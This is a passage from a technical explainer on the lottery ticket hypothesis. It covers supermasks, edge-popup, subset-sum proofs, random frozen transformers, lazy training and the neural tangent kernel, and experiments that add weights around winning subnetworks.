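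If a mask moves weights in the direction training would have moved them, a mask alone should improve an untrained network. Zhou and colleagues took the mask from a trained LeNet, applied it to the initial weights and got nearly 40% of MNIST digits right. The untrained network gets about 10%, with or without a random mask. They named masks that improve an untrained network supermasks. A stricter rule, which kept weights that ended up large without changing sign, reached about 80% on MNIST but only 24% on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

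Those masks were by-products of training the weights. Zhou and colleagues next trained the mask directly and never touched the weights. They gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept, drew a random mask from those probabilities on every pass, and let SGD adjust the probabilities. These are their best test accuracies:

| Network | Mask taken from trained weights | Mask trained directly | Mask trained directly, with rescaling | Weights trained normally |
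|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Rescaling multiplies the surviving weights in a layer by one factor to make up for the missing ones. With rescaling, a masked random LeNet does as well as an ordinarily trained one, and a masked random Conv-6 comes within two points of its trained counterpart.

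### The edge-popup algorithm

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that drawing masks at random hindered the search. Random draws from a large network almost never produce the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradient noisy. Their replacement, edge-popup, does not sample masks at random.

1. Draw the random weights and freeze them. Give every weight a second number, its score.
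2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores, say the top 30%, and treat the others as zero. Run a batch of labelled examples through what is left.
3. Work out the gradient of the error, as in ordinary training.
4. Use it to update the scores of all the weights, including those currently switched off.
5. Repeat for many passes through the data. The weights with the top scores at the end are the subnetwork.

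Step 4 needs a trick. Nudging a score usually changes nothing, because the same weights stay in the top 30%, so the true slope of the error with respect to a score is zero almost everywhere. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore compute the slope as if the selection step were not there. For the connection from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, the update is

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v} \, Z_u \, w_{uv},$$

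where $L$ is the error, $I_v$ the total input to $v$, $Z_u$ the output of $u$, $w_{uv}$ the frozen weight and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The factor $Z_u w_{uv}$ is what the connection delivers to $v$, or would deliver if it were on. If that would push $v$ in the direction that lowers the error, the score goes up. A connection that is off can climb back in this way, hence the name.

The tiny XOR network is small enough to do by hand. Start with equal scores and everything switched on, and take one step at a learning rate of 0.05. The six weights leading into neurons A and B change their scores as follows:

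| Weight | Frozen value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 1.1 | −0.083 |
| A, second input | −1.0 | +0.071 |
| A, bias | 1.2 | −0.167 |
| B, first input | −0.9 | +0.060 |
| B, second input | 1.2 | −0.076 |
| B, bias | 1.0 | −0.124 |

The search now keeps the best four of the six, along with both output weights. This removes the two biases and leaves the mask that solves XOR. Real searches take far longer, and Ramanujan and colleagues ran theirs for 100 passes through the data. They also proved that when the search replaces one connection with another, the error on the current batch falls, provided the error is smooth enough that its slope predicts the effect of a small change.

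On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Keeping very few leaves too little of the network, while keeping nearly all of them leaves something close to the original untrained network, whose predictions are random. The number of possible masks is also largest when half the weights are kept, which Ramanujan and colleagues think is part of the reason. Widening the network helped even when they held the number of surviving weights fixed, so the gain came from having more weights to choose from. In a wide enough Conv-6, a subnetwork with half the random weights performed as well as the full network after training.

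The next experiments, on ImageNet, all kept 30% of the weights. The random weights were either drawn from a normal distribution or all the same size with random signs.

| Network searched | Weights kept | Accuracy, bell-curve weights | Accuracy, random signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.71% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.15% | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 67.95% | 73.3% |

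A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, also scores 73.3%. So the random Wide ResNet-50 contained a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network of about the same size. Fully training the Wide ResNet-50, with its 69 million weights, raises the score to 78.1%.

### Why such subnetworks exist

Ramanujan and colleagues offered an informal argument. Suppose any one subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being close enough to a good trained network. If there are $S$ subnetworks, the chance that all of them fail is about $(1-q)^S$, and $S$ grows so quickly with width that this chance approaches zero. The argument treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share most of their weights, and it gives no estimate of the width required.

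A few months later, *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates a given target network, and gave a size that is sufficient. The proof approximates the target one weight at a time, keeping a random weight close to each target weight and deleting the rest. Finding a random weight within $\varepsilon$ of the target value takes around $1/\varepsilon$ candidates. The errors add up across the network, so each match has to be very close, and the random network has to be enormous.

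Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, noticed that most of this size is unnecessary. Say that the target weight is 0.63 and the random network offers 0.81, −0.35, 0.44, −0.22 and 0.16 in its place. The closest single number is 0.81, which misses by 0.18. But a signal that travels along several parallel connections adds up at the far end, so the mask can keep more than one. Keeping the first, second and fifth gives

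$$0.81 - 0.35 + 0.16 = 0.62,$$

which misses by only 0.01.

Five weights have $2^5 = 32$ subsets, and $n$ weights have $2^n$. Each extra weight doubles the number of available sums, which roughly halves the gaps between them. The number of random weights needed therefore grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Pensia and colleagues take this result from a 1998 theorem by George Lueker on the "subset sum" problem. In their experiment, they allowed about 21 random numbers per target weight for a precision of 0.01. At the same rate, ten times the precision would require about ten more numbers, whereas matching with single weights would require ten times as many.

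An ordinary layer has only one connection between any two neurons, so the parallel routes have to pass through an intermediate layer of neurons. Route $i$ has a random incoming weight $a_i$ and a random outgoing weight $b_i$, so for input $x$ it outputs $b_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i x)$. When $x$ is positive, only routes with positive $a_i$ contribute, and each outputs $a_i b_i x$. The mask keeps a set of these routes whose products $a_i b_i$ add up to the target weight, and a second set with negative $a_i$ does the same for negative $x$. Each layer of the target network therefore takes two layers of the random network.

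For a target of width $d$ and depth $l$, both proofs need a random network of depth $2l$. They differ in the width:

| Proof | Width of the random network |
|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues, as Pensia and colleagues restate it | about $d^5 l^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Pensia and colleagues | about $d \log(dl/\varepsilon)$ |

Both expressions leave out constants. If we also ignore the precision, a two-layer target that is 500 neurons wide requires a network 250 billion times as wide under the first proof and about seven times as wide under the second. Pensia and colleagues also showed that the width can't be reduced much further with two layers, because some targets need a width of at least order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

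They tried the construction on a trained MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons and 97.19% accuracy. They replaced each of its 397,000 weights with the sum of a subset of random numbers, and the accuracy did not change. Choosing the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The method also needed a trained network to copy. The proofs likewise start from a known target network and show that a mask can reproduce it.

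Without a target to copy, a search may not find the best mask. Malach and colleagues point out that an efficient method that always found it would also solve the general problem of fitting small networks to data, which is thought to be intractable. This difficulty concerns the worst case, and it also applies to training the weights, which usually works anyway.

### Transformers and better search methods

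These first proofs covered networks built from plain layers. Transformers also have attention, in which each position in a text computes how strongly to draw on every other position. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) extends the result to transformers, using a random transformer with four times as many layers as the target.

In November 2025 Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved that attention needs no extra layers at all. An attention head multiplies one position by a "query" matrix and the other by a "key" matrix, then combines the two results into a single match score. Nothing comes between the two matrices, so only their product matters:

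$$\text{score} \propto x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j .$$

The subset-sum argument needs two random layers for each target layer, and an attention head's query and key matrices already provide them. Pruning these random matrices makes their product approximate the target's product. The same works for the two matrices that determine what information the head passes on. For $H$ heads and inputs of dimension $d$, each random head needs an inner dimension of around $d\log(Hd^{3/2})$. Otsuka and colleagues also prove a version for whole transformers without normalization layers, although real transformers have these layers. There, the required width can grow with the square of the number of blocks, because errors in early blocks spread to later ones.

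In tests on a small artificial task, the error fell exponentially as the random head got wider, as the theorem predicts. Further tests applied edge-popup to language models from the GPT-2 family, using Wikipedia text for training. The proof requires larger random query and key weights than usual, and making them about 2.8 times larger gave better subnetworks, whose prediction error approached that of trained models. This is encouraging for the theory, although the theorem does not cover these models because their heads have an inner dimension of about 64, far smaller than the input.

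GPT-2 medium, the largest model in any of these experiments, has roughly 350 million weights and is tiny compared with current language models.

In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation network by drawing random weights for one layer and reusing them in every layer, with a different mask for each. On two standard translation tasks, the masked network scored 29.45 and 17.29 in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Those scores are about 85% and 63% of what trained transformers achieve. With word representations from a trained model, the network reached 98% and 92%.

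Most other recent work tries to improve the search. *Double-Scoring* addresses a weakness in edge-popup, which requires choosing in advance how many weights each layer keeps. With a small network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on that choice. *Double-Scoring* proposes adding as many dummy scores to each layer as it has weights, then keeping the top half of the combined list. Dummies in the top half select no weights, so the search determines how many real weights each layer keeps. With 10% of the weights left, the new method reached 78.0%. Edge-popup reached 77.7% when set to keep exactly 10%, so the benefit is not having to choose the number in advance.

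In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) attach to every weight a gate that can be anywhere between closed and open. They add noise to the gates during the search and penalise the expected number that are not fully closed. Because the gates move smoothly, they have real slopes, so the method doesn't need the trick in step 4. On CIFAR-10 it matched edge-popup's 88% in a Wide ResNet-50 while keeping 9.5% of the weights instead of 50%. It also found subnetworks in two vision transformers. One reached 76% with a tenth of its weights, and the other reached 80% with half of its weights, compared with 87.26% for the trained version. Another smooth method, in *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025), reaches 75% in a six-layer network with a quarter of the weights or fewer, a level of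 pruning at which Zhou and colleagues' random drawing fails.

These subnetworks are sparse for strong tickets, but not compared with trained networks. The 88% ticket has over six million weights, while the ordinary trained ResNet-20 from the lottery ticket experiments has 274,000 and scores 91.7%.

### Masking as a form of training

XOR in the tiny network showed that a function can be obtainable by pruning without being active at the start. Supermasks show the same for image recognition and, less completely, for translation and language modelling. How much this has to do with what was in the random network is another matter. Zhou and colleagues headed one of their own sections "masking is training", and for edge-popup that is close to literally true. Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight by

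$$w_{uv} \leftarrow w_{uv} - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v} \, Z_u ,$$

which is the score update without the final factor $w_{uv}$. Multiplying by the weight has a simple effect. The score goes up when ordinary training would push the weight further from zero, and down when it would push the weight back towards zero. In the XOR network, the first step of ordinary training shrinks the two biases, and the first step of edge-popup throws them out.

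A mask search is a restricted form of training. Each weight must be either zero or its random initial value, whereas ordinary training allows any value. Both use the same labelled examples and gradients, and both can overfit, which means fitting the training images but doing worse on new ones. Zhou and colleagues had to stop their searches on Conv-4 and Conv-6 early because the masks were overfitting.

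*Double-Scoring* searched for a mask on untrained weights, then trained the surviving weights in the ordinary way. Accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 83.4%, so the mask search had left almost nothing for weight training to add. The paper also trained subnetworks from two methods that skip the long search and rank weights by their gradients before any training. Those subnetworks started near chance and ended above 83%. A mask from iterative magnitude pruning, the method behind winning tickets, scored 64% on the untrained weights. That mask was derived from trained weights, so it carried information from training back to the untrained network.

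A mask that selects 30% of a Wide ResNet-50's 69 million weights can hold up to about 61 million bits of information. The random weights contain almost none, since a program can regenerate them from the seed. Zhou and colleagues mention that a network could therefore be compressed by storing only the seed and the mask. The seed was picked without any knowledge of the task, so any information about the task in the finished network must have come from the mask.

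The subset-sum proof supports the same conclusion. The five random numbers that made 0.62 also make 0.25, from $0.44 - 0.35 + 0.16$, and −0.41, from $-0.35 - 0.22 + 0.16$, so they don't favour 0.63 over other targets. Pensia and colleagues' theorem shows that, with high probability, a single random network can be pruned into *every* network of the given size. It "contains" both a network that recognises dogs and one that labels every dog a cat. In the XOR network, deleting one more weight, B's −0.9, gives a circuit that computes OR.

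This makes Wentworth's thought experiment about parallel connections of strength 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on look less far-fetched, because the proof uses nearly the same network. Powers of two are the tidiest way to make every total, and by Lueker's theorem, random numbers are almost as good. Shen and colleagues' translator is close to a working example, because its layers all have the same random weights and differ only in their masks.

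Wentworth brought up the example to defend his doubts about dog detectors, after a commenter objected that Zhou and colleagues had shown such circuits at initialization. The commenter granted that 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was not very good. Later searches have found more accurate subnetworks, but Wentworth's reply does not depend on the 65% figure. His claim is about neurons in the intact network, and much of the optimisation consists of cutting those neurons' other connections. Edge-popup's results support his claim, since accuracy falls to chance as the share of connections kept approaches 100%.

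The proofs support one commenter's reply that a random network has enough subnetworks to make up for the number of possible circuits. The commenter added that a circuit might be present without being easy for gradient descent to find. They also asked why the test should be a single neuron, since gradient descent could quickly pick up a weighted sum of neurons if one tracked dogs. Wentworth agreed that the test should be broader than one neuron, but instead of pruning, he preferred his own proposal about small changes to all the weights at once. Another commenter thought Wentworth was overstating how wrong the simple picture is, since every neuron belongs to many circuits and "reliable" could be an easy standard to meet. Wentworth called that plausible.

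Edge-popup counts against Wentworth's argument that nothing would lead gradient descent to strengthen a circuit whose neurons do not yet correlate with dogs. It starts with a network of such neurons, follows the gradient, and ends with a good classifier, so the faint signal in each connection's gradient seems to be enough. However, edge-popup puts the circuit together over thousands of swaps rather than finding a finished one. Its success also doesn't show that ordinary training works this way, since ordinary training can change the values of the weights.

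A result by Malach and colleagues comes close to measuring how much the cutting contributes. They studied masks that can only delete whole neurons from a network with one hidden layer, and so can only select neurons that were already there. They proved that these masks are about as powerful as leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the output weights. That method is much weaker than masking individual weights, because it cannot efficiently reproduce even a single ReLU neuron with arbitrarily chosen weights, which a mask on individual weights can do easily.

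## Learning with the inner weights frozen or nearly still

A mask changes what a random network computes by cutting connections. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, instead kept every inner weight of small transformers at its random value and trained only the input and output layers.

A transformer starts with an embedding layer, which turns each token (a word, digit or other symbol) and its position into a list of numbers. It ends with an unembedding layer, which turns the final list into a prediction. Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding and unembedding layers and froze everything in between. In their main experiments, the frozen part had two layers with 25 million random weights and a width of 1,024, meaning that 1,024 numbers represent each token. The trained layers held between 0.4% and 2.4% of all the weights, depending on the task.

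There were four tasks. Modular addition asks for the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 199. "Needle in a haystack" gives a list of up to 30 markers with a value after each, then repeats one marker and asks for its value. The other two are adding ten-digit numbers and judging whether a string of parentheses balances. These are the median accuracies over ten random initializations:

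| Task | Both ends trained, width 1,024 | Both ends trained, width 16 | All weights trained, width 16 | Only the output end trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The modular addition test used sums that were not in the training data, so the trained input and output layers had not just memorised the answers. The wide random transformers succeeded consistently across initializations, so the results didn't depend on a lucky one. They also beat a fully trained LSTM, an older type of network, at decimal addition, where the LSTM got 53%. The parentheses task is the weakest evidence of the four, because a transformer whose attention is replaced by a plain running sum also gets 97% on it.

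Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic capabilities before training. The last column shows that these capabilities are not active at the start. A trained output layer can only take a weighted sum of the network's final numbers, and on three of the tasks no such sum came close to solving the problem while the inputs kept their random codes. The network computes the function only after training finds suitable codes for the inputs.

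### How new input codes change a frozen network

The tiny XOR network shows how this can work. Its two neurons start out linear on all four inputs, so training only the output weights cannot produce XOR. But if each input of 1 is replaced with 10 and both output weights are set to 0.07, the same two neurons are enough. The outputs for the original inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) become 0.15, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.43, which are all correct with a cutoff of 0.5. The larger inputs make the two biases negligible, which has nearly the same effect as the mask that deleted them.

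In transformers, Zhong and Andreas call the equivalent process "subspace selection." The 1,024 numbers for each token define a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the trained embeddings keep the activity in a small part of that space where the random layers happen to do something useful. In the random transformers trained on modular addition, ten directions account for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, 64% after the first layer and 45% after the second. The ten most variable neurons account for only about 3%, so the computation is spread over the whole network rather than confined to a sparse subnetwork. On the haystack task, however, the random transformers' activity is less concentrated than that of fully trained ones.

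In a more direct test, random transformers had to imitate smaller random transformers. They did well when the target was very narrow, but their error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Apparently, a random interior 512 wide can reproduce a particular computation only if that computation needs no more than about a dozen dimensions. The four algorithmic tasks fit within this limit. For example, Zhong and Andreas show by construction that six dimensions are enough for modular addition.

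The objection to supermasks also applies here, because the search over input codes supplies part of the solution. But the search has much less freedom than a mask that chooses separately for every weight. For modular addition, it adjusts about 204,000 numbers, and the other 25 million weights stay at values unrelated to arithmetic.

### Where a frozen interior fails

Transformers with random, frozen inner weights memorised arbitrary facts poorly. Zhong and Andreas trained transformers of width 128 on 262,144 random associations. The fully trained transformer got 80.5% of them right, while the one with only its embedding and output layers trained got 4.5%. The second had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored much less in each one, at 0.4 bits compared with 2.9.

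Language was also hard for random transformers. On TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, the best one reached a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. It had a width of 512 and about 10 million trainable weights, but did only about as well as a fully trained model with a width of 32 and 0.7 million trainable weights. Its stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic but made little sense.

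Extra random layers did not help with the stories, and they made arithmetic much less accurate. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found that random transformers add ten-digit numbers perfectly with two layers but get only 23.5% right with eight. They attribute the drop to stacked random layers making the representations of different tokens more and more alike, until the output layer can hardly distinguish them. Some of this failure may therefore come from how the random weights are scaled rather than from the absence of trained structure.

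*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a pretrained language model, with six frozen random layers of the same width. The random layers allowed some learning on copying and addition, but the pretrained layers did better on both. The third task was Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next value is the XOR of its two neighbours. With the random layers, training error stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps, while the pretrained layers made clear progress. The comparison used only two random initializations, but it suggests that pretraining on text gave the Gemma layers something reusable that random weights lack.

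### The tangent kernel and lazy training

In a very wide network, the inner weights may hardly move during training even when they are free to. The output then stays close to the linear formula behind "within linear reach", $f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights. The slopes in $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ depend on the input and the random weights but not on $\Delta$, so they act as a fixed set of features, and training only chooses how much of each to add. The older *random features* method keeps only the slopes for the output weights, which amounts to freezing the hidden layer and fitting a weighted sum of its neurons. The full formula also includes the slopes for the hidden weights, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so its set of features is richer but still fixed.

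The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similar two inputs look in terms of these slopes:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

If a small gradient step raises the output for $x$, the kernel gives the relative amount by which it also raises the output for $x'$. In the untrained XOR network, the kernel is 6.02 between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 2.13 between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A step that raises the output for (1, 0) therefore raises the output for (1, 1), which should be low, almost three times as much as the output for (0, 1), which should be high. The network has to change its kernel to learn XOR.

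A very wide network may fit its training data without its weights moving far. Its output adds up contributions from a huge number of neurons, so a tiny change in each is enough to change the total a lot. The slopes of the output with respect to the weights then stay nearly constant, and a linear approximation around the initial weights remains accurate to the end of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this lazy training and showed that it comes from the scale of the output rather than from width itself. Almost any model whose output starts at zero will train this way if that output is multiplied by a large number $\alpha$, because the weights then need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to reach the same targets and so stay where the approximation holds. Scaling the output down pushes a network towards *rich* training, in which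 its internal features change.

### Wentworth's tangent-space tickets

In 2021 Wentworth proposed that the real lottery tickets are the functions this formula can produce, which make up the *tangent space*. Each training example gives one equation, which sets the formula's output for that input equal to the correct answer. A large network has far more weights than examples, so many values of $\Delta$ solve all the equations, and on this account training picks one of them more or less at random. Gradient descent still takes many steps to reach a solution, though in principle Newton's method, which solves linear equations directly, could reach one in a single step.

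The proposal gives "selection" a precise meaning and avoids the implausible claim that a random network already has a neuron for dogs. But it doesn't easily explain why trained networks do have such neurons. *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features*, a post from the same online debate, points out that in the infinitely wide limit, the functions computed by the inner neurons don't change. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a related model of wide networks.) A car detector in the trained network would therefore have to be there at initialization, which Wentworth's counting argument makes very unlikely. The post adds that such a network would hardly benefit from pretraining, because it would have the same random features for the second task as for the first.

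Wentworth accepted the proof but doubted the interpretation, because features might be weighted sums of many neurons, and such a sum can change noticeably even when no single neuron does. The post's author replied that only special sums would change, mainly the one that already gives the output. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) gives Wentworth some support by proposing a definition of features under which they evolve during lazy training. However, that doesn't help explain individual neurons that come to respond to cars.

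Even very large networks can avoid lazy training. *Tensor Programs IV* (Yang and Hu, 2021) showed that, in the infinite-width limit, networks cannot learn features under the standard scaling but can after simple changes to it. Whether real networks stay in their tangent space is therefore an empirical question.

### Accuracy gaps between linear and full training

Chizat and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with widened versions of two standard image networks. They set $\alpha$ to ten million to make training lazy.

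| Method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Random features (earlier result) | not given | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points may partly reflect how poorly the linear models were trained. A linear model with so many weights should be able to fit its training images almost perfectly, but the training column shows that these got barely more than half of them right. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some directions in the linear problem are so weak that gradient descent barely progresses along them. The tangent space may therefore contain much better functions than those gradient descent found. They cite a linearised network with a specially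 designed architecture that reached 77.4%, which is a fairer estimate of what the approach can do but still well below ordinary training.

*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) compares ordinary and linearised versions of LeNet at up to 60 times the usual width. At the largest width, the gap between them had nearly closed on an easy task, MNIST's handwritten digits, but was still substantial on CIFAR-10. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that ordinary networks did significantly better than linearised ones even on a two-class version of CIFAR, after both had trained for 200 epochs.

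*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) disputes the usual explanation for such gaps, attributing them at least partly to plain SGD. It reports that an infinite-width model based on a stronger training method, similar to the widely used Adam, eliminated the gap in its experiments. If this explanation is right, low accuracy in a linearised model is weak evidence that a task requires new features. Ordinary networks may still learn new features even when the task doesn't require them, so researchers have to examine how the networks change to find out.

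### How far practical networks depart from the linear formula

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, observed that the tangent kernel typically changes during training, whereas it would stay the same if training were lazy. They also observed that with larger learning rates the final kernel matches the training targets more closely. In the XOR example, this means that inputs with the same answer become more similar under the kernel.

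Much of this change can happen early. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel on ten images while a vision transformer trained for 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and had settled by about epoch 200. In *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a linear approximation around partly or fully trained weights predicts the final network much better than one around the initial weights. Wentworth's picture may therefore be roughly right for later training, but with a set of functions that early training has already reshaped. Rewinding experiments on lottery tickets similarly showed that large networks settled on a region of solutions only after some training.

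Attention may be especially far from the lazy regime. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, calculate that a network with a simplified form of attention would need a width of more than $10^{24}$ to approach its lazy limit on MNIST, and more than $10^{29}$ on CIFAR-10. The attention in their network has no trainable weights of its own and compares every training image with every other, so this is only indirect evidence about the transformers in language models.

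Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained actual language models with up to 1.9 billion weights. In a network with $L$ layers, they multiplied what each block adds to the running signal by $L^{-a}$ and compared $a = 0.5$ with $a = 1$. Their toy calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights, $w_1 w_2$. When training changes both, the product changes by

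$$w_1\Delta_2 + w_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_1\Delta_2 ,$$

and the linear formula misses the last term. With $a = 0.5$, that term's share of the change shrinks like $1/\sqrt{L}$, so deep networks have blocks that are almost linear in their own weights. With $a = 1$, its share is the same at any depth.

To reach the same error, the non-lazy setting needed 12% less compute than an established scheme that does not adjust for depth in the best-shaped large model, and 34% less in one with 179 layers. The setting with nearly linear blocks needed about 20% more in both cases. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because learning rates chosen on a two-layer model carried over to deep models only with $a = 1$. Lazy blocks also lowered test scores only modestly, averaging 54.3% on six language tests in the best-shaped model, compared with 55.2% for the non-lazy setting.

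A network's features can change even when its blocks are lazy, which may be why lazy blocks hurt performance so little. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes very deep networks in which the movement of each layer's weights shrinks towards zero, but the small effects accumulate across layers and change the features. Small weight movement is therefore not enough to show that a network has kept its original features.

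### Tasks that do and do not need new inner structure

The random transformers show that a network can learn a task without training its inner weights if the task takes only a few steps in a few dimensions. Recognizing handwritten digits requires almost no new features if the network is wide enough. The evidence suggests that CIFAR-10 does require them, though this depends on how the dispute over training methods is resolved.

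Language modeling needs trained inner weights, but Dong and colleagues found that some of them can stay untrained. They froze only the query and key matrices, which determine where each position in the text attends, and trained everything else. The error on educational web text rose only from 3.05 to 3.16. On a haystack task like Zhong and Andreas's, the model got 97% right and formed an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The trained parts of the network had learned to give the random matrices inputs that produced the right attention pattern. When Dong and colleagues instead fixed the attention pattern itself at random, so that it didn't depend on the text, accuracy on the haystack task dropped to 11%, though the same model still got 100% on modular and decimal addition.

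New features can also matter on a simple task if the network has to generalise. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a continuous version of XOR with one region of inputs held out. Only the rich networks got the held-out region right. They had learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, whereas the lazy networks still used the random mixture of inputs they started with.

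A network may also build new structure that its task doesn't require. It can learn modular addition with its inner weights frozen at their random initial values, but when all the weights can move, training changes the inner ones anyway. For example, the small modular addition models in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) are not in the lazy regime. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training gradually refines the mechanism they found in random transformers or arrives at a different one.

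## Winning subnetworks put back into larger networks

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent on a full network finds and trains a winning ticket. People often take this to mean that one good ticket is enough for the whole network to succeed. Martinelli and colleagues tested this interpretation by adding new weights around subnetworks they knew would train well.

### A winning start plus one random neuron

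The teacher-student experiment trained one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network (the teacher). Success is unambiguous in this setup because a student with as many neurons as the teacher can in principle reach zero error, so a student that stops improving above zero is stuck.

The teacher had two inputs and four hidden ReLU neurons. Martinelli and colleagues trained 100 four-neuron students from different random weights, and seven reached zero error to within numerical precision. They checked that the other 93 had stopped improving, so that students that were still learning slowly would not count as failures.

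Martinelli and colleagues used the initial weights of the seven successful students as winning tickets. They built five-neuron students by copying a ticket's four neurons and adding a fifth with random weights, drawn 30 different times for each ticket. Only about 65% of these students succeeded, so having a ticket did not guarantee success.

One extra neuron can do this much damage because it affects the output from the first step. This changes the error used to train the other four neurons, which may then leave the path that led to the solution. The XOR network shows how large such an effect can be. In the good six-weight subnetwork alone, the slope of the error for A's output weight is 0.011. Putting the two biases back raises the slope to 3.98, over 350 times as large, although none of the six weights has changed. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first step then moves that weight from 0.90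 to 0.70, whereas it would hardly have moved in the subnetwork alone.

The fifth neuron must also end up either having no effect or sharing a role with another neuron. Martinelli and colleagues use this requirement to explain how the lottery ticket hypothesis can be true while the conjecture is false. Pruning removes weights that training has already brought close to zero. The tickets it finds therefore come from runs in which the surrounding weights happened to approach zero, and they may not do so in another network.

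### Regrown connections in an image classifier

Martinelli and colleagues ran a second test on Conv-6, one of Frankle and Carbin's original networks for CIFAR-10. They found tickets by iterative magnitude pruning, then switched half of the pruned connections back on, chosen at random, and gave them new weights. In one version, they picked these weights to oppose the ticket's learning. If $\theta_T$ stands for the ticket's weights and $\theta_{adv}$ for the regrown ones, they searched for

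$$\min_{\theta_{adv}} \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_T} L(\theta_T, \theta_{adv}),\; \nabla_{\theta_T} L(\theta_T, 0)\big),$$

which makes the ticket's first gradient point as nearly as possible in the opposite direction from the gradient it would have alone. After that they trained the whole regrown network normally.

This attack targets only the first step, but the regrown networks still ended up less accurate than the tickets alone at almost every level of pruning. The added connections raised accuracy only for the sparsest tickets, where Martinelli and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity made up for the disruption.

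They also tried giving the regrown connections ordinary random weights, and accuracy was as good as the ticket's or slightly better. Martinelli and colleagues reply, correctly, that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. But the conjecture is about ordinary networks, where nobody has chosen the other weights to cause trouble, so the random version seems the more relevant test. It doesn't confirm the conjecture, since a regrown network could match the ticket's accuracy without relying on the ticket. The 65% result is better evidence that a ticket isn't sufficient, because it didn't depend on adversarially chosen weights. However, it comes from a tiny network in which the added neuron is a fifth of the hidden layer.

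### Why 70 subnetworks are not 70 chances

The popular argument that larger networks train better because they hold more tickets makes a numerical prediction. Suppose that a four-neuron network fails to learn some task 90% of the time. A network with eight hidden neurons contains

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

subnetworks of four neurons. If one good subnetwork is enough, and if each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the whole network fails only when all 70 do. The probability of that is $0.9^{70}$, or about 0.0006. Doubling the width would turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The prediction is even more extreme if we count connections. Each neuron in a network with two inputs and one output has three connections, and there are about 2.7 million ways to choose 12 connections out of 24.

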